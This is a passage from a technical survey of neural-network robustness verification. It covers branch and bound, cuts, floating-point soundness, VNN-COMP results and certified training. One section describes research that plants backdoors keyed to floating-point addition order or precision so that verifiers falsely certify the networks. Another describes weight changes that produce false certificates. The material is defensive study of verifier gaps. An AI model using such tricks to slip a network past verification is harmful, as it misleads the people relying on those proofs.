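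The verifier can also split the input region. Cutting the example's square at x1 = 0 and x1 = 0.5 gives three strips, with triangle bounds of about 1.33, 1.8 and 2.4. All are below 2.5, so this proof also takes three cases. But halving the range of each of n inputs creates 2^n boxes, so input splitting suits networks with few inputs. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, splits inputs for smaller networks and problems, and neurons for larger ReLU networks, according to its developers' description in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

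### How β-CROWN uses a split

A split fixes one neuron and also restricts the inputs. In the case x1 − x2 ≥ 0, only half of the example's square remains. A linear program can include this condition as one more constraint, but solving a linear program for each of thousands of cases is slow. Bound propagation is much faster, but its last step takes the worst input over the whole region and so ignores the condition. β-CROWN (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses a multiplier to add the condition to bound propagation.

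For example, in the case x1 − x2 ≥ 0, the verifier might compute an upper bound on z3 = a1 − a2, the input to the extra neuron from the discussion of α-CROWN.

1. The split makes the second neuron linear, so the verifier uses a2 = x1 − x2. The first neuron is still unstable and keeps its upper line, (x1 + x2)/2 + 1. Backward substitution gives z3 ≤ −0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.
2. Over the whole square, this expression reaches 3, at the input (−1, 1). But there x1 − x2 = −2, so that input does not belong to the case.
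3. The verifier adds β(x1 − x2) to the expression, where β is zero or positive. At every input in the case, this term is at least zero, so the sum is still a valid upper bound there. At inputs outside the case, the term is negative and lowers the expression.
4. The bound is now the largest value of (β − 0.5)·x1 + (1.5 − β)·x2 + 1 over the whole square. For β between 0 and 0.5, this equals 3 − 2β.
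5. The verifier adjusts β by gradient steps, together with the slopes α of any unstable neurons, and resets β to zero if it becomes negative. At β = 0.5 the bound reaches 2, the true maximum.

For a case with z ≤ 0, the verifier adds −βz instead. Each split neuron has its own β, which enters the calculation when backward substitution reaches that neuron's layer. Any nonnegative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can stop optimizing at any time. If the limits l and u are fixed, the best values of α and β give the same bound as the triangle linear program with all the split conditions. This follows from linear programming duality, in which each β is the weight of one condition.

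The multiplier β isn't always needed. When the verifier split the original example network into three cases, each bound already reached its maximum at an input in that case, so β would have stayed at zero.

The method suits graphics processors because all the cases share the same weight matrices. They differ only in which neurons are fixed and in the values of α, β and the limits, so the verifier can stack hundreds of cases and process them in one series of matrix multiplications. A linear programming solver is harder to run in parallel because it follows a different sequence of steps for each case.

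### Cutting planes

Verifiers can also tighten the relaxation during the search by adding cutting planes, or cuts. A cut is a linear constraint that excludes some of the relaxation's false behaviours without excluding any true ones. The constraint a1 + a2 ≤ 2 is a cut for the example network.

GCP-CROWN, published in 2022, adds cuts to bound propagation with the same kind of multiplier. The verifier adds γ(2 − a1 − a2) to the rival score, where γ is zero or positive. The cut guarantees that this term is never negative, so the result is still an upper bound. Propagation with the triangle's upper lines then gives a bound of 3 − γ for γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1 the a1 and a2 terms cancel and the bound is 2, so the verifier needs no split. A cut can link neurons in different layers and can include the on-or-off variables δ. Mixed-integer solvers routinely generate such cuts, and GCP-CROWN can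 use them.

BICCOS obtains cuts from the branch-and-bound search itself. Suppose the verifier proves that no counterexample exists when neuron 5 is on and neuron 9 is off. Any counterexample must then satisfy

δ5 ≤ δ9.

This constraint applies in every other case. Wherever the search fixes neuron 5 as on, it can also fix neuron 9 as on, which saves a split. Unlike an ordinary cut, the constraint may exclude true behaviours of the network, but only ones already proved harmless. BICCOS also tries to drop conditions that the proof did not need, because a cut with fewer conditions rules out more cases. Solvers for logical formulas learn from failed cases in a similar way, and Kaulen and colleagues report that another verifier, NeuralSAT, adopts their technique directly.

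### Splitting curved functions

A ReLU has two linear pieces, so one split removes all of its relaxation error. Sigmoids, products and other curved functions have no linear pieces. GenBaB extends branch and bound to these functions by dividing the range of a neuron's input at a chosen point and drawing new bounding lines on each part.

For the product qk in an attention head, when q and k both range from −1 to 1, the linear bounds at the midpoint are 1 away from the true product. Splitting the range of q at zero halves its width, so the error at the midpoint of each part falls to 0.5. Another split of q would halve the error again, but no finite number of splits would make it zero. The number of cases therefore has no fixed maximum, unlike in a ReLU network, and the search can take very long if the smallest margin is close to zero.

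The best point for a split also varies. Zero is the natural choice for a ReLU because the function bends there, but a sigmoid bends gradually. GenBaB computes good split points in advance and looks them up in a table during the search. It chooses which neuron to split by estimating how much each split would improve the final bound.

### Which choice pays

In theory, tighter relaxations need fewer cases. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound with the best layer-by-layer relaxation never needs more cases than branch and bound with a single-neuron relaxation, when each uses its worst order of splits. They also construct a network on which the layer-by-layer version needs exponentially fewer cases, and exponentially less time, than branch and bound with DeepPoly.

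However, Mao and colleagues want exact bounds, so they count cases as if a search with single-neuron bounds continues until every neuron is stable. By that rule, the example network needs four cases with single-neuron bounds and one with the joint relaxation. A robustness verifier can close a case as soon as the margin is positive, which is why three cases were enough. The theorem also leaves out the computation needed to find the best relaxation, which they acknowledge is already heavy for large networks.

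They add that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-neuron relaxations, but a 2022 method by Ferrari and colleagues, which is in their reference list, guides branch and bound with multi-neuron relaxations. The cuts in GCP-CROWN can also link several neurons. According to the description that Ladner and colleagues reproduce for 2026, α,β-CROWN combines both strategies. It uses β-CROWN for splits and GCP-CROWN and BICCOS for cuts, and on smaller networks it can give a mixed-integer solver the tight bounds from α-CROWN.

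Recent tests also tighten bounds inside a search instead of replacing the search. One example is the input refinement of Koller and colleagues, which slowed each round but left fewer subproblems to check. Their 2025 results for the hardest queries, and for proofs and counterexamples separately, were:

| | Collision avoidance, without refinement | Collision avoidance, with refinement | Sentence classifiers, without refinement | Sentence classifiers, with refinement |
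|---|---|---|---|---|

| Most subproblems for one query | 133,438 | 36,134 | 293,304 | 114,065 |

| Queries proved | 138 | 138 | 298 | 311 |
| Counterexamples found | 47 | 47 | 575 | 652 |

On the collision-avoidance networks, the average number of subproblems fell by a factor of 2.5, but the longest round took 2.6 times as long. If typical rounds slowed down as much, an average query would save almost no time. The hardest query saved more, since the largest number of subproblems fell by a factor of 3.7. The tool settled the same number of queries either way, so the benefit was faster solving.

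On the sentence classifiers, refinement settled 90 more queries, 77 by finding counterexamples and only 13 by proof. Narrowing the region to the inputs that might be unsafe evidently makes unsafe inputs easier to find. The experiment is therefore better evidence that refinement helps find counterexamples than that it makes difficult proofs possible.

The α,β-CROWN team reports a similar saving from Clip-and-Verify, a method it added in 2025. The method discards parts of a case that the verifier has already ruled out, then tightens the limits of the neurons for what remains. In its statement in Kaulen and colleagues, the team says this reduced both the problem size and the total running time by more than 50% in one application, neural Lyapunov functions, which engineers use to prove that a controlled system settles into a stable state.

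The best choice depends partly on the training method. For a network trained with Wong and Kolter's bound, the triangle relaxation is nearly exact, so a fast relaxation settles most queries and a few splits can settle the rest. For small networks trained on attacked images, splitting clearly works better than perfecting the single-neuron relaxation, as the 27-point gap in Salman and colleagues' experiments shows.

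When a network has only a few inputs, the verifier can split the input region and use bounds that are quick to compute, adding refinement for the hardest queries. In larger ReLU networks, splitting neurons is more practical, and cuts are most useful when many unstable neurons depend on the same inputs. The evidence for this use of cuts is mostly theoretical. The 2025 tests cover collision avoidance, sentence classification and control, but do not compare cuts with extra splits on large image classifiers at equal computing time.

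## Whether the proof holds for the network as it runs

A proof of robustness usually applies to a network that computes with real numbers. In use, the network computes in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of digits and rounds the result of each operation. A verifier can therefore prove that the margin is positive throughout a region even though the running network mislabels an input in that region.

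### Rounding and the order of addition

Machine-learning software usually works with 32-bit numbers, which keep 24 binary digits. This format can store every whole number up to 2^24 = 16,777,216, but it rounds 16,777,217 back to 16,777,216. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms:

(2^24 + 1) − 2^24 = 0, but (2^24 − 2^24) + 1 = 1.

Suppose a network computes a margin as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 − 0.5. The true value is 0.5, but adding from left to right in single precision gives −0.5, so the network outputs the rival class.

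Rounding errors are usually far smaller than this, but they still matter when the margin is close to zero. Suppose the correct class in the example network always scored 2.0000001. The rival scores at most 2, so the network is robust. But 32-bit numbers just above 2 are about 0.00000024 apart, so the computer stores the correct class's score as exactly 2, and the two classes tie at the input (1, 0).

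The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software library and the number of inputs the machine processes at once. On parallel hardware, it can also vary between runs.

### Theoretical and deployed soundness

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds contain the outputs of the real-number network, even though the verifier computes in floating point. It is practically sound, or sound for the deployed network, if its bounds contain every output the network can produce where it runs. Those outputs depend on the precision, the rounding rule and the order of addition, so the bounds must cover every order the machine might use.

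Verifiers usually achieve theoretical soundness by outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. If a verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24 from left to right in 32-bit floating point, every step is exact and it returns the interval [2, 2]. A machine that instead starts with 2^24 and adds the ones one at a time loses both to rounding and returns 0, which is outside the interval. If the verifier had used the machine's order, outward rounding would have given [0, 4], which contains both results.

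Szász and colleagues prove that interval arithmetic with outward rounding is sound for the deployed network if it uses the same fixed order of operations and the same precision as the network. If the machine may add terms in any order, some sums can fall outside the computed interval. The same holds for zonotopes and the linear bounds of DeepPoly and CROWN. Sorting the terms by size does not solve the problem, and they suspect that finding the order with the smallest or largest result is NP-hard. Exact arithmetic in the verifier does not help either, because the result still describes the network computed with real numbers rather than the deployed one.

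### Backdoors that depend on the machine

Researchers showed in 2021 that rounding could invalidate proofs. Zombori and colleagues exploited numerical errors in a verifier's solver, and Jia and Rinard exploited differences in precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

Szász and colleagues built networks whose behaviour depends on how the machine adds. They took an MNIST network trained with Wong and Kolter's method and inserted a neuron that adds fixed numbers, such as 512 ones, 2^53 and −2^53. In the 64-bit format, 2^53 corresponds to 2^24 in the 32-bit format. In the expected order, the sum is 512 and the network works normally. If the machine starts with 2^53, the ones are lost to rounding, the sum is 0, and a backdoor changes the label. Other versions respond to different sums or to the precision.

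An active backdoor reduced accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%. One backdoored network, run with the same software on the same graphics processor, had an accuracy of 0.11% when it processed images one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them ten at a time.

The researchers then ran eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, DeepZ, RefinePoly and RefineZono) in ten configurations on the first 100 test images. A practically sound verifier would not have proved any of the images robust.

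| What triggers the backdoor | Configurations that proved no image robust | Configurations that proved at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Order of addition, easiest to detect | 10 | 0 |
| Order of addition, harder | 4 | 6 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 | 10 |
| Precision | 0 | 10 |

The four configurations that passed the harder test were DeepPoly, DeepZ and the two tools that build on them. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because these tools may use wider intervals or happen to add numbers in a different order. Every backdoor except the hardest became active in at least one of the eight environments they tried, so the failures on the hardest one concern behaviour that is possible but that nobody observed.

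### Ordinary networks

An attacker has to plant these backdoors, so they don't show how often rounding invalidates a proof for an ordinary network. Murray (2026, *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*) tested this with a certifier that computes in exact fractions and whose code is formally verified. The certifier certifies an input if the input's margin exceeds L·ε, where L is an upper bound on how fast the margin can change.

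For three image classifiers running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found false certificates only at ℓ2 distances between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. In 16-bit arithmetic, these distances rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. At the distances researchers normally use, such as 0.3 for MNIST, a search among images with ordinary 8-bit pixels found no false certificates. The search could have missed some false certificates, but most test images passed the check by margins much larger than the rounding errors.

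Murray then changed the MNIST network's weights, adding a million to the input of every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The network's accuracy barely changed, from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but the search now refuted 24 of these certificates. Similar changes led to 204 refuted certificates on Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images, and 370 (7.9% of those issued) on CIFAR-10.

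The same manipulation works on the example network if we add B = 16,777,218 to the input of each hidden neuron and subtract 2B from the rival score. With real numbers, neither neuron is unstable and the rival score is 2·x1, so a linear bound proves a margin of at least 0.5. At the input (1, 1), the hidden neurons output 16,777,220 and 16,777,218. Their sum is 33,554,438, but 32-bit floating-point numbers of this size are 4 apart, so the machine rounds the sum to 33,554,440. Subtracting 2B then gives a rival score of 4, which is higher than the correct class's score of 2.5. If the machine subtracts 2B from the first output before adding the second, it gets the correct rival score of 2.

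### Bounds that include the rounding

A verifier can avoid searching through orders by using a looser bound that holds for all of them. If a machine adds n numbers and rounds each result to the nearest available number, the total error in any order is at most

(n − 1) × u × the sum of the numbers' sizes,

where u is 2^−24 in 32 bits. For 1 + 1 + 2^24 − 2^24, this allows an error of about 6, so the result lies between −4 and 8. The range includes the 0 that outward rounding missed. An allowance like this for every operation removes the gap, provided that the verifier knows the precision and rounding rule and that no number becomes too large for the format.

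Murray's new certifier follows a similar approach. It requires the margin to exceed L·ε plus a bound on the effect of rounding anywhere in the region. A larger L could not replace the extra term, because rounding can change a score by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The stricter check loses few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where a high-precision run of the network before deployment recovers most of the loss. The check still takes only milliseconds per input. By comparison, GPUPoly, which also allows for rounding, lost most of its certificates on most of the networks in 32 bits.

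Murray's method covers fully connected networks whose activation functions add no rounding error, so it allows ReLU but not sigmoid or tanh. He checked the theory with a proof assistant, but the Python program that applies it has not been verified this way. For deeper models, *TAO* (2025) bounds the rounding error of each operation separately and calls it impractical to carry these bounds through the whole network.

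Another approach is to verify the program code that runs the network. This could remove the gap between the proof and the network as it runs, but current tools are far from doing so. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

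Developers can also change the deployment. If the machine always adds in one known order, outward rounding in that order is enough. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as another option, because its rounding error has a known limit.

### Proofs that a separate program can check

Verifiers are large programs and can contain bugs, so even a correct method can produce a false proof. Checking the whole verifier is rarely feasible, so the verifier can instead output its proof for a much smaller program to check.

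Such a proof can list the cases of a search and, for each case, the weights that combine its constraints into a bound. When x1 + x2 ≤ 0 in the example network, the first neuron is off. Adding half of x1 ≤ 1 and half of −x2 ≤ 1 to the second neuron's upper line gives a2 ≤ 2. The checker only has to add the inequalities and confirm that the list includes every case.

The verifier Marabou can produce proofs for several piecewise-linear activation functions, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding could affect the check as well. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes a later checker as the first for neural network verification to be certified correct.

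Proofs can become very long because every case needs its own entry. The best algorithm in *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reduced their size by 37% to 82% on average and the time to check them by 30% to 88%. Existing tools also cannot produce proofs when they replace the network with a simpler abstract one. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a two-part proof, showing that the abstract network has the property and that this network includes all the original network's behaviour.

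Proof checking detects a verifier's mistakes on each query, but if the proof describes a real-number network, checking it does not show that the result holds for the network as it runs. The false certificates in Murray's experiments came from a formally verified program that made no rounding errors of its own.

### Planted counterexamples

False proofs often go undetected on ordinary test problems, because nobody knows the right answer unless an attack finds a counterexample. SoundnessBench, from the α,β-CROWN team, contains networks with planted counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find. SAT ReLU uses networks built from logical formulas with known answers. The 2026 verification competition used both. Ladner and colleagues report that NeuralSAT gave eight wrong answers on the 60 SoundnessBench queries and α,β-CROWN gave one. On the 100 SAT ReLU queries, a deliberately simple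 tool called SuperSimple gave 14 wrong answers.

These tests can show that a verifier is unsound, but passing them does not prove that it is sound. They also do not reduce the gap between the network as verified and the network as it runs. Most of them leave out the deployment environment, which Szász and colleagues test directly with backdoored networks.

### When a counterexample counts

Rounding also makes it harder to decide whether a counterexample is valid. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same input could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another. They published one set of results with no tolerance and another that accepted counterexamples within 0.000001 of a violation.

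Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organisers run the network on that input with a fixed version of the reference software. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and refutes any rival's proof. If the output comes within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool still gets full points, but the counterexample cannot refute a rival's proof.

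Ladner and colleagues explain that a tolerance on the constraints changes the problem, so a correct proof of the original property and a counterexample to the looser version could both count as right. But requiring an exact violation could penalise a tool for a mathematically valid counterexample that the reference software evaluates slightly differently.

Suppose the correct class in the example network always scored 2.00005. The network would be robust, but the input (1, 0) would come within 0.00005 of a tie. Under the rule, a tool that submitted this input as a counterexample would get full points, and so would a tool that proved robustness, even though the two answers contradict each other.

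The organisers acknowledge that the reference software also rounds. Using one fixed version makes the decisions reproducible, but a counterexample very close to the boundary may still be valid in one implementation and invalid in another.

### Wrong answers in 2025 and 2026

The organisers count a missing or invalid counterexample as a wrong answer, along with a proof that a valid counterexample refutes. The counts for the main track were:

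| Tool | 2025, no tolerance | 2025, tolerance of 0.000001 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 | 2 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 | 94 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 | 1 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| nnenum | 0 | 0 | 58 |
| α,β-CROWN | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Agate | did not enter | did not enter | 955 |
| SuperSimple | did not enter | did not enter | 14 |
| ACT | did not enter | did not enter | 10 |

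The tolerance raised the 2025 total of "errors" from 62 to 495, although the tools' answers were the same. For every tool, the number of errors rose by as much as the number of accepted proofs fell, so the extra "errors" were proofs contradicted only by counterexamples that needed the tolerance. Most came from SobolBox, whose developer says that it infers safety from samples and that these answers are not sound.

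The rules, tools and problems had changed, so the 2026 total of 1,135 is not evidence that verifiers got worse. Agate's developer partly blames a late bug that made its counterexamples invalid. The counts can also omit false proofs, because a false "robust" answer could pass as correct if no tool found a valid counterexample. The organisers list scoring against known answers only as an idea for the future.

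### Where rounding enters each strategy

Approximation leaves a gap between the computed bound and the true margin, which may absorb small rounding errors. A complete verifier has less protection from these errors because it can prove robustness even when the true margin is barely positive. Rounding can also break the assumptions behind a relaxation. In exact arithmetic, the softsign function, x/(1 + |x|), never falls as x increases, so its values at the ends of an interval bound it. But *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* shows that in 32-bit floating point it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003.

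Outward rounding is easy to include in layer-by-layer propagation, but the speed of GPUs makes it tempting to leave out. PyRAT's developers claim floating-point soundness only for its calculations on CPUs. In tests by Szász and colleagues, the attack of Zombori and colleagues succeeded against MIPVerify, which relies on a mixed-integer solver, but failed against tools based purely on bound propagation.

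A search over a finite set of inputs can run the deployed network itself, so each check includes that machine's rounding. If those are the only possible inputs and the machine always adds in the same order, testing them all shows whether the deployed network is robust. Methods that use a Lipschitz constant to cover the inputs between grid points need an extra allowance for rounding, as Murray's certifier does.

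Errors in the verifier that checks a clustering method's regions carry over to the method's results. If Reluplex wrongly reported that a DeepSafe region contained no counterexample, DeepSafe would mark the region safe, and a system that used the region as a guard would accept every input inside it. BaVerLy builds on MIPVerify, which failed three of the four backdoor tests.

In the 2026 competition, 801 of the 1,135 wrong answers came from boxes around groups of sentence variations, the kind of region that Casadio and colleagues use. Agate alone gave 661 of them. The published counts do not separate false proofs from invalid counterexamples, so they do not show whether these boxes make false proofs more likely.

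## How large a network each strategy can reach

A network's size, usually given as its number of parameters (weights and biases), is a poor guide to how hard the network is to verify. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries about an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but only 123 of 200 queries about two image classifiers with fewer than 80,000 parameters each.

### What "large" can mean

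At least five quantities affect the work:

| Quantity | What grows with it | Methods it limits most |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | time and memory for one pass through the network | propagation |
| Unstable neurons | looseness of the bounds, number of cases | relaxations, neuron splitting |
| Inputs that can change | number of points or boxes needed to fill a region | grid search, input splitting, clustering |
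| Radius ε | number of unstable neurons, chance of a real counterexample | all |
| Known inputs to cover | number of separate proofs | checking one input at a time |

Propagation only requires repeated passes through the network, so on a GPU it can handle networks with millions of parameters, as long as the bounds stay tight enough to be useful. Approximation with a general solver is limited to much smaller networks, because a linear program needs variables for every neuron and a semidefinite program needs a matrix entry for every pair of neurons.

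Clustering needs enough labelled data to fill the regions it proposes, and filling them becomes harder as the number of inputs grows. It can also prove only properties that its verifier can prove. DeepSafe, for example, relied on Reluplex, which restricted it to networks with a few hundred neurons.

The radius ε affects every method, because increasing it loosens the relaxations and eventually brings in real counterexamples. One set of competition queries tests networks with up to 7.4 million parameters that recognise objects in a room while the camera moves. Three tools settled 99 of the 100 queries, but the camera movements were tiny, for example a hundredth of a millimetre.

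A proof for one image covers only images close to it, so the number of known inputs matters. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each of six classifiers, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It ran out of time on 2,994 of the 60,000 queries. Those timeouts alone would take nearly 35 days on one machine.

### The same network can be easy or hard

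The classifier with 138 million parameters is VGG16, in which DLV had earlier searched a small part of one layer. α,β-CROWN settled most of the VGG16 queries in under 30 seconds each, but three took more than 17 minutes. The queries differed only in the image and the region, and the regions ranged from changes to a single pixel to changes to the whole image.

Another benchmark contains networks with up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Most of their weights are zero, because the designers stacked several separate calculations into one network. α,β-CROWN took about eight seconds on the largest.

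Difficulty can also increase without any change in what the network computes. A tool called Relusplitter rewrites a network so that it gives the same outputs but has more unstable neurons. One way to do this is to take a stable neuron that passes on its input z unchanged and replace it with

c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z).

This equals z for every value of z. But if c lies inside the range of z, both new neurons are unstable. The network gains only a few parameters, but a verifier that splits on neurons may face up to four times as many combinations.

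### How the competition works

The annual competition, VNN-COMP, started in 2020. Research groups propose benchmarks, each a set of related queries, and each query consists of a network, a property and a time limit. The networks share one file format, ONNX, and the properties share another, VNN-LIB. The organisers run every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost. Each team can choose between a machine with many processor cores and one with a GPU, and in 2026 ten of the 13 tools ran on a GPU.

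In the scoring system Ladner and colleagues describe, a tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, −150 for a wrong answer, and nothing if it times out or gives no answer. One wrong answer therefore cancels fifteen correct ones. There is no bonus for speed. On each benchmark, the organisers scale the points so that the best tool has 100, and a tool with a negative total gets 0. The final score is the sum over all benchmarks, so a benchmark with 12 queries counts as much as one with 1,080.

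The teams also vote on the benchmarks. Those that at least half the participants support form the regular track, and the others form the extended track. In 2026, the regular track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 queries, for a maximum score of 2,400. The extended track had six benchmarks with 245 queries.

### Results on six benchmarks

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Region | Best result | Best tool |
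|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | ranges of encounters, no ε | 186 of 186 (100%) | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck, PyRAT |
| Text (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | boxes around sentence variations | 1,080 of 1,080 (100%) | α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | ε not stated | 160 of 200 (80%) | α,β-CROWN |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | ε not stated | 178 of 200 (89%) | Vibecheck |
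| VGG16 | 138 million | 150,528 | one pixel to all pixels, ε not stated | 18 of 18 (100%) | α,β-CROWN |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | ε = 1/255 | 200 of 200 (100%), disputable | ACT |

The results include both proofs and counterexamples. CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are sets of small photographs with 100 and 200 classes, respectively. The classifiers here have 17 to 19 convolutional layers.

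The ACAS Xu networks show how much verifiers have improved. Queries on these networks originally took anywhere from seconds to days to verify, and some runs never finished. In 2026 the time limit was 116 seconds, and α,β-CROWN took about two seconds on many of the queries. Three tools settled all 186 queries, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

On the text benchmark, the regions are boxes around variations of a sentence, as in the experiments of Casadio and colleagues. Two tools settled every query within 20 seconds. They verified 418 boxes and found inputs that the network misclassifies in the other 662, so verifier performance no longer limits what can be proved about these small classifiers.

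The shares for CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet are not certified accuracies, because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed both benchmarks, removed images that plain CROWN could already verify. For CIFAR-100, it kept a small share of images with known adversarial examples, about 18%, to catch unsound tools. All 127 of α,β-CROWN's proofs on CIFAR-100 were therefore on harder images. However, the team had trained these networks with CROWN's bounds, which probably made them easier to verify than ordinary ones.

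The results on vision transformers are harder to interpret. ACT reported proofs for all 200 queries, in less than 1.5 seconds each. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, and Vibecheck proved 111. Before the competition, the α,β-CROWN team had removed images for which a strong attack found an adversarial example and images that a simple method could easily prove robust. Ladner and colleagues warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. No tool found a counterexample, so a program that always answered "robust" would also have received full points.

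ACT's record elsewhere is a reason for caution. On a benchmark about distorted images of digits, it gave wrong answers on seven of the eight queries that had counterexamples. It may still have a better method for transformers, but the competition results cannot establish this.

The filtering also exaggerates the contrast between VGG16 and the transformers, because the transformer queries were selected for difficulty, while most of the VGG16 queries were easy. But attention also makes verification harder, because it involves products and softmax.

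### Which strategies the tools use

| Place | Tool | Score | Main methods | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | linear bounds, splitting, cuts | 1 |
| 2 | Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | linear bounds, zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programs, splitting | did not enter |
| 3 | PyRAT | 1,813.6 | zonotopes, splitting | 3 |
| 4 | NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | relaxed bounds, splitting, learning from failed cases | 2 |
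| 5 | NNV | 1,149.5 | star sets | 5 |
| 6 | CORA | 1,055.5 | zonotopes, splitting, input refinement | 4 |
| 7 | Bright | 1,000.5 | linear bounds, splitting | did not enter |
| 8 | n2v | 984.5 | star sets, zonotopes, intervals | did not enter |
| 9 | SuperSimple | 665.3 | linear bounds without splitting | did not enter |
| 10 | ACT | 650.3 | abstract interpretation, splitting | did not enter |
| 11 | nnenum | 489.3 | star sets | 6 |
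| 12 | SobolBox | 450.8 | sampling and optimisation, no sound proofs | 7 |
| 13 | Agate | 0 | intervals, input splitting | did not enter |

Every tool except SobolBox combines approximation with propagation. The top places went to tools that add case splitting and run it on a GPU. Vibecheck's developers built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool, and it gave no wrong answers in the regular track.

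SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how far propagation gets without splitting. It runs an attack, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and stops there. It proved 544 queries in the regular track, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On a benchmark of malware classifiers, it proved 120 queries to α,β-CROWN's 121, but it proved none on CIFAR-100 or TinyImageNet. This comparison makes simple propagation look weaker than it would on an ordinary test set, because several benchmarks leave out queries that CROWN can prove.

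None of the tools clusters inputs. The competition does little to reward clustering, because each query comes with a fixed region and the tool must answer each query separately. In the text benchmark, the sentences were grouped before the verifier started. A tool like BaVerLy, which shares one calculation among several images, could not do so under the current rules. Ladner and colleagues list a batch-processing mode among their ideas for future competitions, which might change that.

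### What the ranking cannot show

A score depends on both the tools and the benchmarks chosen. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 benchmarks in the regular track. This is not necessarily unfair, since other teams also proposed benchmarks and all of them voted, but a team is likely to propose problems that its own methods can express.

Scaling each benchmark's scores to the best tool can also hide what the tools achieved. On a benchmark of traffic-sign classifiers whose weights are mostly restricted to 1 and −1, α,β-CROWN received the full 100 points for 36 counterexamples and no proofs. Vibecheck found 22 counterexamples and received 61.1 points. The 38.9-point difference is more than half of the overall gap between first and second place, but it doesn't show which tool is better at proving robustness.

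Wrong answers on one benchmark can change the ranking. On the text benchmark, NeuralSAT answered 963 of the 1,080 queries correctly but 86 incorrectly, so it scored 0. If those 86 had counted as "no answer", it would have gained 89.2 points and finished just ahead of PyRAT. The penalty is reasonable, since a false proof is worse than none, but the order of third and fourth place here depends more on reliability on one small classifier than on the size of network either tool can handle.

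Comparisons between years also need care. Kaulen and colleagues ranked seven tools in 2025, on 16 regular and nine extended benchmarks. NeuralSAT fell from second in 2025 to fourth in 2026, but both reports list the same software version, so if the listing is correct, the tool itself did not change. PyRAT ran without a GPU in 2025 and with one in 2026, so its improvement relative to NeuralSAT may come partly from the hardware.

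The teams can also tune their tools before the competition, so a good score may overstate how well a tool would perform with its standard settings on a new network. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning, and the organisers hope to reduce tuning in future.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

Developers can make verification easier by including a robustness bound in training. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, which is large when the network scores the correct class too low. For a training image whose margins over the rival classes are m1, m2 and so on, a common loss is

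log(1 + e^(−m1) + e^(−m2) + …).

In certified training, the developer chooses an ε and propagates the ball of radius ε around each image through the network to the output. This gives a lower bound on each margin, which replaces the margin in the loss. Because the loss falls as the margins rise, the loss computed from these bounds is at least as large as the worst loss anywhere in the ball. Reducing it pushes the whole ball towards the correct class.

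In the example network, the true smallest margin is 0.5, which gives a loss of log(1 + e^(−0.5)), or about 0.47. Interval analysis gives an upper bound of 4 on the rival score and therefore a lower bound of −1.5 on the margin, which gives a loss of about 1.70. Most of the loss the developer would be training to reduce comes from the looseness of the bound.

In practice, intervals often train better networks than tighter bounds do, although one would expect the opposite. One likely reason is that intervals take little compute, which matters because training has to recompute the bound for every image many times. Another is that the interval bound changes gradually with the weights, whereas the bound from a tighter relaxation may jump.

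The extra neuron from the discussion of α-CROWN, with input z3 = a1 − a2, shows such a jump. With limits l = −2 and u = 2, CROWN's rule sets the lower slope for a2 to 1, and the upper bound on z3 is 3. If training lowers the second neuron's bias even slightly, u drops below −l, the slope becomes 0 and the bound falls to 2. Training follows the gradient of the loss, which does not reflect this drop. The interval bound on z3 is 2 before and after the change.

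Relaxations with parallel lines avoid this jump, but their slopes have the form u/(u − l). Later layers multiply these slopes together, so the final bound can be a complicated function of the weights that is hard to optimise.

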